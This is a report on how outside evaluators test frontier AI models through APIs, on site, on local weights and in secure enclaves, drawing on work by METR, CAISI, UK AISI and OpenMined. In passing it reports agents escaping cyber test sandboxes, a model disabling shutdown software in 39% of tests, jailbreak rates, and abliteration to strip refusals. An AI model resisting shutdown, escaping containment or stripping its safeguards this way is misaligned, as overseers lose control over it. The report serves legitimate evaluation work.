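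A safe harbour from the developer would not protect anyone from export or privacy law. Even if the developer promised not to sue a British tester, the US Commerce Department could still bar her from using the model.

### Questions to settle before anything is sent

The evaluator and the developer should answer these questions in writing, with legal advice in each country involved:

1. What will cross a border? The list should include weights, questions, answers, activations, logs, internal documents, encryption keys and people.
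2. Who will have access, and what are their citizenships and permanent residencies? Contractors and cloud administrators count too.
3. Does any licence requirement apply to this version of the model today? An "is informed" letter can be confidential, so the evaluator should ask the developer directly.
4. Where are the computers, including backups? Could the software redirect a request to another country or another model? Fable 5, for example, passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.
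5. Could the answers be controlled technology? If so, who may read and grade them, and where?
6. Does the evaluator's own country restrict the export of the questions?
7. Do the test data or logs identify anyone, and what is the legal basis for sending them abroad?
8. Do the developer's terms allow this evaluator, this country and this kind of attack? If not, has someone with authority signed an exception?
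9. Who applies for any licence, and does the testing period begin only once it arrives?
10. If a government stops the test halfway, who deletes or returns the questions, and may the evaluator publish what it has found so far?

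## Testing through the developer's interface or on its premises

If the institute can legally send its questions abroad, it can run the biology test while the weights stay with the developer. It can query the model over the internet or send staff to work on the developer's premises. Remote access is enough to collect answers, but the institute needs a closer arrangement to see internal documents or talk to the people who trained the model.

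### Running a test through the API

The developer first sets up an account that can reach the unreleased model and issues a key, a secret code that the institute's software sends with every request. Anyone who steals the key can use the model. To limit this risk, METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation send prompts or see the answers (METR, 2026). Its staff also learn to avoid less obvious leaks. For example, a meeting title on a room-booking screen could reveal which company METR is working with, and so could denying that METR has access to a particular model.

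These precautions are reasonable. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key and later probed METR's public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Even if the agreement names the model version, the institute needs to check which version it is testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that GPT-5's outside testers received early versions. The institute should save the version name with each answer, and it could also ask the model the same 20 harmless questions every morning. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the developer had altered the model or its settings, though a small update might go unnoticed.

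The evaluation also has to account for filters. For GPT-5, organisations testing biological and cyber abilities received the model both with and without its safeguards. OpenAI also gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and let them try their own biology scenarios. The institute could put all 300 questions to both versions, but it couldn't tell from a refusal alone whether the model or a filter had caused it. The developer can show which by returning a distinct code whenever a filter blocks an answer.

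Rate limits cap how fast an account can use a model. They matter most when testing agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Suppose the institute adds 50 such tasks and runs each ten times, using two million tokens (fragments of words) per run. The billion tokens would take about 17 hours at a million tokens a minute, or about a week at 100,000. If the server rejects a request because of the limit, the institute should repeat it, since counting the rejection as a wrong answer would make the model look less capable than it is.

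Encryption protects the questions on their way to the developer, but the developer's servers must decrypt them before the model can process them. The engineers who maintain those servers, and any cloud company that owns the hardware, may then be able to read the questions. A biology test is especially exposed because the developer's misuse monitoring screens for questions about dangerous pathogens, and an automated alert could send the institute's best questions to a human reviewer. The institute should ask the developer to exempt its account from these alerts, or at least to name the people who will handle them.

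### Zero logging

OpenAI says it gave GPT-5's testers "zero-data retention where needed". Under this arrangement, the server holds a prompt in memory while the model answers, then discards it. Copies can also end up outside the main log, in error reports, misuse-monitoring systems, backups and caches (temporary stores that speed up repeated requests), so the promise has to cover those too.

The institute can't check from outside whether the developer's server has deleted a question, because the server would return the same answer if it had secretly kept it. An inspector could look at the server's settings, but would learn only about the machines the developer showed them that day.

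An evaluator can sometimes detect later that a developer broke its promise by training a new model on the questions. One method is to include a canary, a unique random string, with the text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) ends with one. If a later model can complete the string, the developer almost certainly trained it on a copy of the text. If it can't, the evaluator learns little, because the model may not have memorised the string, or the developer may have removed it and kept the questions.

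The institute could also split its questions at random, send 150 now, and keep the other 150 until the developer's next model is ready. It would then test that model on both halves. Suppose the model answers 80% of the old questions correctly but only 60% of the fresh ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/150 + 0.6 × 0.4/150), or about 5 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, while a 5-point gap could easily be. The 20-point gap would point to a leak, although the questions might have leaked from somewhere other than the developer's logs. The institute could not repeat the check with the same questions, because the developer's servers would by then have received the fresh half too.

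Neither method would detect an employee who read the questions but didn't use them for training. Zero logging is therefore reasonable protection against contamination if the developer has a reputation to lose, but poor protection for classified questions.

### Working inside the company

An on-site evaluator works under the host's rules. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture.

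These exceptions limit the evaluator to what the task requires, on a need-to-know basis. They would rarely hinder the biology testers, who need the developer's pathogen results more than its customer records. But a limit can exclude information that turns out to matter. For example, if a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator who couldn't see the architecture might trust the written reasoning too much.

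Company computers make it harder for documents to leak, but they can also let the company see what an evaluator opens, searches for and writes, so the institute should ask whether the developer monitors them. It also needs a rule about notes. The developer could let testers take away their conclusions and a list of the documents they read, while detailed notes stay on its machines until someone clears them. The institute should set a deadline for clearance and keep the right to consult the notes later, in case anyone disputes its report.

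Evaluators who need a developer's documents can sometimes review them remotely. OpenAI arranged a remote review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Most outsiders lack the computing infrastructure and expertise to repeat that work, so outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead. OpenAI changed its final process in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

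### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first two reviews of 2026 also relied on documents. For the March review, Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the May review, METR saw further evidence about whether the model could automate research, including the questions from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

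Anthropic had stated that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold, which was roughly whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. Five employees had initially given higher answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, which made Anthropic's statement inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

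An API test could not have found any of this. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use. METR's access was also limited, since it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with employees.

Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of the sabotage report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five. It thought publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. It also corrected two of the labels, noting that one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained only commercially sensitive information and that the safety passage also concerned operational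 security. METR said the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions.

Anthropic also checked METR's own text before publication. METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and changed nothing in May. But Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either review, a power that METR said it wanted to remove from future agreements. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so the public could at least have noticed if it never appeared.

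In a larger pilot, METR got technical access to four competitors' models and reviewed unpublished information about their abilities, alignment and control measures. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Separate reports would let METR discuss each company's secrets with that company without revealing them to the other three, but the public can't compare the private reports with the published one.

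### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can follow a model's development. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy it would pay directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

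The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. According to a Reuters report on NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and three tiers for outside evaluators. The table compares these with earlier terms.

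| Arrangement | What the evaluator gets | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts for tests before release (published in 2025) | Early versions of models, with deeper access if the test needs it | OpenAI reviews and approves |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, March and May 2026 | Unpublished documents and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Access for a narrow investigation | Anthropic approves |
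| Anthropic's second tier | More information | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Anthropic's third tier, METR only | Access similar to an employee's | The evaluator, but Anthropic can require redactions |

OpenAI's terms could limit what the institute can publish from the biology test. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, its confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work an evaluator produces with them. That could include the institute's scores on its own questions. One excerpt lets researchers publish results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available, but OpenAI doesn't normally release a helpful-only version to the public. The institute would need written approval to publish its most informative scores, perhaps for years. It should negotiate an exception for total scores before it sends any questions.

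Evaluators in Anthropic's top two tiers can publicly dispute a redaction as long as they don't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because bank examiners represent a regulator that can require a bank to admit them, while METR needs an invitation.

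METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing the first review on 20 October and the second on 5 November. The first came five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so METR had probably done much of the work under earlier terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, is a better guide to what deep access can produce.

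METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't weigh it themselves. This is a serious loss because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

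The redaction terms also look broader than Anthropic had suggested. In October the company said it could require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, but according to METR's November report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Perhaps the categories are wider than they sound, or the assessment had separate terms. The institute should ask to see the list of categories before it agrees to any redactions.

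At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how the company monitors its internal agents. METR published the results on 22 October. OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other evaluators followed in November but are too recent to judge by their results.

### Investigating an incident

An inquiry into an incident needs different access from a pre-release test, because investigators have to reconstruct what happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants to know whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

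Its inquiry with Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face was much narrower. OpenAI planned for two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice when the first data were not enough. The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from checking how the model behaved in other situations.

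By early October METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide. METR's list of updates showed no report on them by 5 November, although the list omits some of METR's publications. METR's own estimate was weeks or months, so the delay alone doesn't suggest that Anthropic has blocked anything.

### Keeping a tested agent off real networks

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents began in cyber tests that should have had no route to real systems. In Anthropic's case, misconfigured test environments let Claude models reach the open internet. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. An evaluator with a test planned during the halt would have had to wait, even if its own set-up was safe.

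In a remote test, the model runs on the developer's servers, but software on the evaluator's machine usually carries out the agent's commands. If the model writes a command to contact another computer, the evaluator's machine makes the connection. On the developer's premises, the developer's machines usually run the model and carry out its commands. A shared set-up is riskier because each party may assume that the other has closed the connection to the internet. This could happen if a contractor builds a practice network and the developer runs an agent inside it.

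Whoever runs the machines that carry out the model's commands should be responsible for closing their connection to outside networks, because nobody else can do so reliably. The developer should still warn the contractor about any earlier escapes and be able to stop the model from responding. Before the first run and after every change to the settings, both should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The practice targets need names and addresses that no real organisation uses.

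Under zero logging, the evaluator is responsible for monitoring the agent as it works, so it must keep complete logs and check them live. It could also agree to send the developer an alert that contains the agent's network activity but none of the test questions.

A contract can settle whether the developer or the contractor pays for damage, but an organisation that never signed it keeps its own rights and might have a claim against either or both, depending on the country. The agreement should therefore also name who will contact the victim and set a deadline for doing so. The institute can avoid most of these problems for its biology questions, because a text-only model with no tools can't connect to anything.

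### Dependence on the host

An evaluator can learn more on the developer's premises than at any other venue. An institute that held the weights on its own machines could study the model in great detail, but it wouldn't know how the developer had worded a staff survey or what happened during training. Employees can also explain a strange result in minutes, or mention a document the evaluator didn't know existed.

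However, the host chooses which documents to offer first, owns the computers and can refuse to renew the arrangement. An evaluator with enough money can depend less on the host. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and free tokens. METR could buy tokens for a public model, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased one.

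OpenAI, by contrast, offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable findings, but an assessor may still worry that criticism would keep them from being invited back.

An evaluator's best protection is the right to publish what it asked for and didn't get. METR has used this right well, and its account of the November redactions makes readers less likely to mistake the published evidence for all of the evidence. The right gives less protection if the host can veto the entire report.

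For the biology test, the institute could run its ordinary questions through the API, with the filters off and the developer promising to log nothing. Two specialists could then review the developer's own pathogen tests, on site if the developer won't send the documents. The institute should keep any classified questions out of both arrangements.

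## Running the weights on the evaluator's own machines

The institute could keep even its classified questions to itself if it ran the model on its own computers. If the model's weights are published, it would only need to download them, and American export rules generally exempt such weights. Trask and colleagues call protecting a private test this way "trivial" for these models, but they know of no developer that has shared a closed frontier model's weights in readable form for this purpose.

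A developer can close an API account in seconds, but once it has sent out its weights, it can only ask the evaluator to delete them. The weights alone may also not be enough to run the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model in Google's enclave trial, relies on proprietary code, and the trial team decided that replacing that code with open-source parts would take too much engineering work.

Most of the published experience with local testing therefore comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese. These models are also widely used. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to different models, went to open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. That figure excludes use by companies that run the models on their own hardware.

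### Checking the files

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, comes as 96 files totalling about 1.56 terabytes, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). After downloading such files, the institute should calculate each one's cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if even one number in the file does. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the file arrived complete and unaltered.

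Some older file formats for weights can contain a program that runs when someone opens the file. Safetensors, the format Moonshot used, stores the weights without any program. DoorDash, an American delivery company that uses Chinese models, told congressional investigators that it checks hashes and allows only secure formats.

These checks protect the institute's computers from tampered files, but they don't show that the model is safe. If the developer had trained a backdoor into the weights, the hashes would still match.

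### How much memory the model needs

The institute next has to choose a precision, which is the number of bits used to store each of the model's weights. Eight bits make one byte, so a model with 744 billion weights takes up about 744 GB at 8 bits per weight and 1,488 GB at 16. A common server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. That is too little for the 16-bit version, but it holds the 8-bit version and leaves 384 GB for the text the model is processing.

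The largest open models need more than one such server. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the model, so a 1.56-terabyte download works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter. News Anyway reports that DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Minimum number of 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 744 billion | 8 | 744 GB | 6 |
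| Example | 744 billion | 16 | 1,488 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8 | 1,600 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | About 4.5 | 1,560 GB | 12 |

Lower precision saves memory but can make a model slightly worse, so the evaluator has to decide which version to test. The American centre CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the 8-bit version of the Chinese company's model because that seemed to be the one Z.ai gave its users.

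Cloud companies rent out these chips by the hour, and their prices vary widely and change often. At an illustrative $4 per chip per hour, eight chips would cost $32 an hour, or about $5,400 for a week, even if they sat idle for most of it. Paying per token can be much cheaper for a small test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a cyber run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Those estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI didn't use the developers' own services for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

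### Running the test and keeping records

Serving software loads the weights and produces the answers. Moonshot recommends vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. The evaluator also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and a limit on how long it can reason. A poor choice can make a capable model look weak. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt from Z.ai on how to lay out its answers, so CAISI used the prompt.

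To check its set-up, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one on graduate-level science questions and one on competition mathematics. It got similar scores, which makes a serious configuration error unlikely. But both tests use short questions, so they might not reveal a fault that appears only when the model works for hours with tools. CAISI could add one long public task.

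If the institute has the weights on its own machine, it can disconnect the computer from the internet, which is impossible when every answer comes from the developer's servers. Disconnecting keeps the biology questions private and, in a cyber test, protects other people. *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports a security company's claim that Kimi K3 got out of a UK AISI test environment. A rented server offers less protection than one the institute owns, because the cloud company controls the hardware, so the institute should run classified questions only on machines it owns.

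Anyone repeating the test will need the hashes, the versions of the serving software and harness, the type of chip, the settings, the prompts and the full transcripts. They also need to know how the evaluator measured effort. CAISI limited GLM-5.2 to a million weighted tokens on some agent tasks. It counted output tokens in full and new input tokens at 23%, then added 2% of all input, including text the model had already read. An agent that wrote 500,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 1 million were new, would use 500,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens. A second evaluator who set the limit at a million unweighted tokens would stop the same run less than a tenth of the way through.

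Even with identical settings, the answers may differ slightly, because chips can add up numbers in a different order and round them differently. The institute should run each question several times and report how much the answers vary.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI ran 19 tests on three DeepSeek models and four American ones, and published its first results that September in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

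| Published | Model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
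| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | 32% on a test of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), compared with 76% for leading American models |

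CAISI ran the 2025 DeepSeek models from their weights instead of using the company's API, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). It downloaded GLM-5.2's files from Hugging Face to cloud servers it controlled, without using Z.ai's API or other companies that host the model. CAISI doesn't say why, but secrecy is a likely reason, because it would otherwise have sent private tests to a Chinese company. However, it tested the American models through cloud APIs, so its private questions still passed through computers it didn't control.

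In PortBench, one of those private tests, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although the two models were almost level on public science questions, at 90% and 91%. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6. Contamination of the public questions could explain this pattern, but V4 Pro may also be worse at long programming tasks.

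The eight-month estimate comes from item response theory, a method for marking school exams whose questions vary in difficulty. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and scales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve around 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's score was close to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

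Testing a model before its weights are out can limit an evaluation, as it did with Kimi K3. Moonshot opened its API on 16 July and published the weights ten days later. In between, the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests and attributed this to K3's "hosting setup" without explaining further. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

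ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4% on ExploitBench in this assessment, although CAISI had reported 21.4% earlier that month. Neither institute explains this three-point difference, but it is much smaller than the 44-point gap between K3 and the American models.

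The K3 assessment appears to be the latest CAISI has published on a Chinese model. Moonshot promised to release the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

### Whether the tests were fair

The language around the first evaluation invited suspicion. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the report called Chinese models "adversary AI". Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Winsome Marketing argued on its blog that the government had built the conclusion into CAISI's instructions. CAISI doesn't seem to have answered this directly.

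The instructions explain why CAISI looked for weaknesses in Chinese models, but they don't show that it measured them wrongly. Some of its later findings favoured the Chinese companies. V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own short cyber tasks and, like CAISI before it, found that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but the British institute had less reason to make American companies look good.

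CAISI says it committed to its set of tests beforehand, which is a reply to the charge that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. Its chart comparing the two sets of results is still selective, because the CAISI half shows only tests on which V4 Pro fell behind. The full results are a fairer guide because they also include three mathematics tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can't repeat the private tests. The institutes also didn't name the American models behind the 76% average in the Kimi K3 comparison (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so readers can't tell whether K3 trailed models that anyone could buy or models that only a few approved partners could use.

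The safeguards comparison is the hardest to interpret. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public receives them, and the Chinese models with only the refusals they had learned in training. That matches what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, which comes without filters, but Z.ai's own service may have filters that CAISI never tested. CAISI acknowledges that tests through the companies' APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

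### What the evaluator gains and loses

An evaluator that holds the weights can keep its questions secret without relying on anyone's promise, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model during the evaluation. The evaluator can read activations and exact word probabilities, fine-tune the model, or use abliteration, which finds the internal pattern behind refusals and removes it from the weights. The institute could therefore make its own helpful-only version of GLM-5.2 for the biology test. CAISI chose not to do this, so its figures measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. In its cyber tests, UK AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again a few times.

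An evaluator that runs the weights on its own machines tests the model without the developer's filters, standing instructions, tools and monitoring. A test through the developer's API includes these, and other companies that host the model may add their own. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the API in October 2026. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Those results apply to the service that customers use, but Fangcun had to send its test scenarios to DeepSeek's servers to get them.

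A person who wanted GLM-5.2's help with a pathogen could download the model and remove its refusals, and Z.ai's filters would not stop them. Running the biology test locally therefore measures the greater danger. If a ministry wanted to know whether its staff could safely use Z.ai's chatbot, the institute would have to test the chatbot itself, with questions it was willing to let Z.ai see.

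## Running the test in an enclave that neither side can read

If the developer of a closed model won't hand over the weights, the institute can propose a secure enclave, which would hide the weights from the institute and the questions from the developer. Hiding the questions would guard against both contamination and deliberate gaming of the test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide its abilities on them, or to behave safely only on those questions.

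### How an enclave works

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory. They can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call these the problems of privacy and veracity.

An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The processor derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. If an attacker learned the secret numbers, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to sign certificates, nobody could rely on the signatures.

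To keep data private, the chip creates a second, temporary key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave holds in main memory. Software can't read this key, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. An engineer who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), which work slightly differently. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that an Nvidia GPU leaves data in its built-in memory unencrypted but encrypts what passes between it and the main processor. They work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves.

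The enclave also has to show which software it is running. As the computer starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. This is called measurement. The chip then signs a report of these hashes, called an attestation. The user supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, which lets the user set up an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave rather than on another machine.

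A hash by itself shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To find out which one, somebody has to build the program from its published source code and get the same hash. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces an identical file. The institute could rebuild the program itself or ask a university to, and it takes only one honest person getting a different hash to expose a substitution.

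The program must also protect the secrets it handles. A genuine attestation could describe a program that emails every test question to the developer. Enclave software therefore leaves out features such as remote login and restricts outgoing messages. Users also need to read the code or rely on someone who has.

Only the chip maker can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for these. But the layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't install a special version to spy on just one customer.

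### The seven steps of a double-blind evaluation

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the company that runs the computer, but a joint test has two customers who also need protection from each other. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed enclaves for private benchmarks as an alternative to trusting a third party with both sides' secrets.

Trask and colleagues explain the principle with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, and only then sends in a balance.

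A double-blind evaluation applies the same idea in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One side launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or test to practise on. They can skip this step if the model uses a standard interface.
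5. Each side uploads its private files and its code, with sensitive lines blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side downloads the other's redacted code, with evidence that the hidden lines use only approved functions, and decides whether to accept it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they chose beforehand.

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, handles the uploads and approvals.

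Redaction makes the method more complicated than the millionaires' puzzle, in which both people can read the whole program. A developer may want to hide how its model works, and an evaluator may want to hide how it scores answers. However, programmers build models largely from functions in public libraries such as PyTorch, for operations like adding and multiplying arrays of numbers. These functions contain no trade secrets and are fairly easy to separate from functions that open a network connection. If every hidden line uses only functions from an approved list with no route to the network, the hidden code can't send the questions out. A tool called syft-restrict checks this when each side submits its code.

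The evaluator's list of functions has to be stricter than the developer's. The evaluator usually receives the result, so its hidden code could in principle copy some of the weights into what looks like a score. The functions on its list must therefore be unable to reach the network or reveal the model's secrets.

An approved list limits where data can go, but hidden arithmetic could still detect a question about pathogens and steer the model towards a harmless answer. The institute could look for this by asking the same model some less sensitive biology questions through the API and comparing the answers.

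### The trials in 2024 and 2026

OpenMined first tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. Neither Anthropic nor AISI risked any secrets, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential questions. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and the run took 71 seconds.

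In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) say that the run took under two hours, which is consistent with OpenMined's much more precise timing. They add that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, so the trial was designed to hide the questions but not the method. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks that centre and Google for early funding and support, so neither is a disinterested judge of the software.

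In the 2026 trial, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with real confidential prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute then ran its own private set. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

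AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the results, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free API credits from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

Trask and colleagues describe the set-up but give no scores, so readers can't tell how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is, or whether it behaves the same way inside an enclave as it does for customers. Google could answer the second question without revealing anything private by running a few hundred public prompts on both versions and publishing the results.

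Even describing the set-up reveals something about the size of the model's weights, which can be highly sensitive, as McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Google's trial used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory, which suggests that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has fewer than 40 billion parameters if each takes 16 bits.

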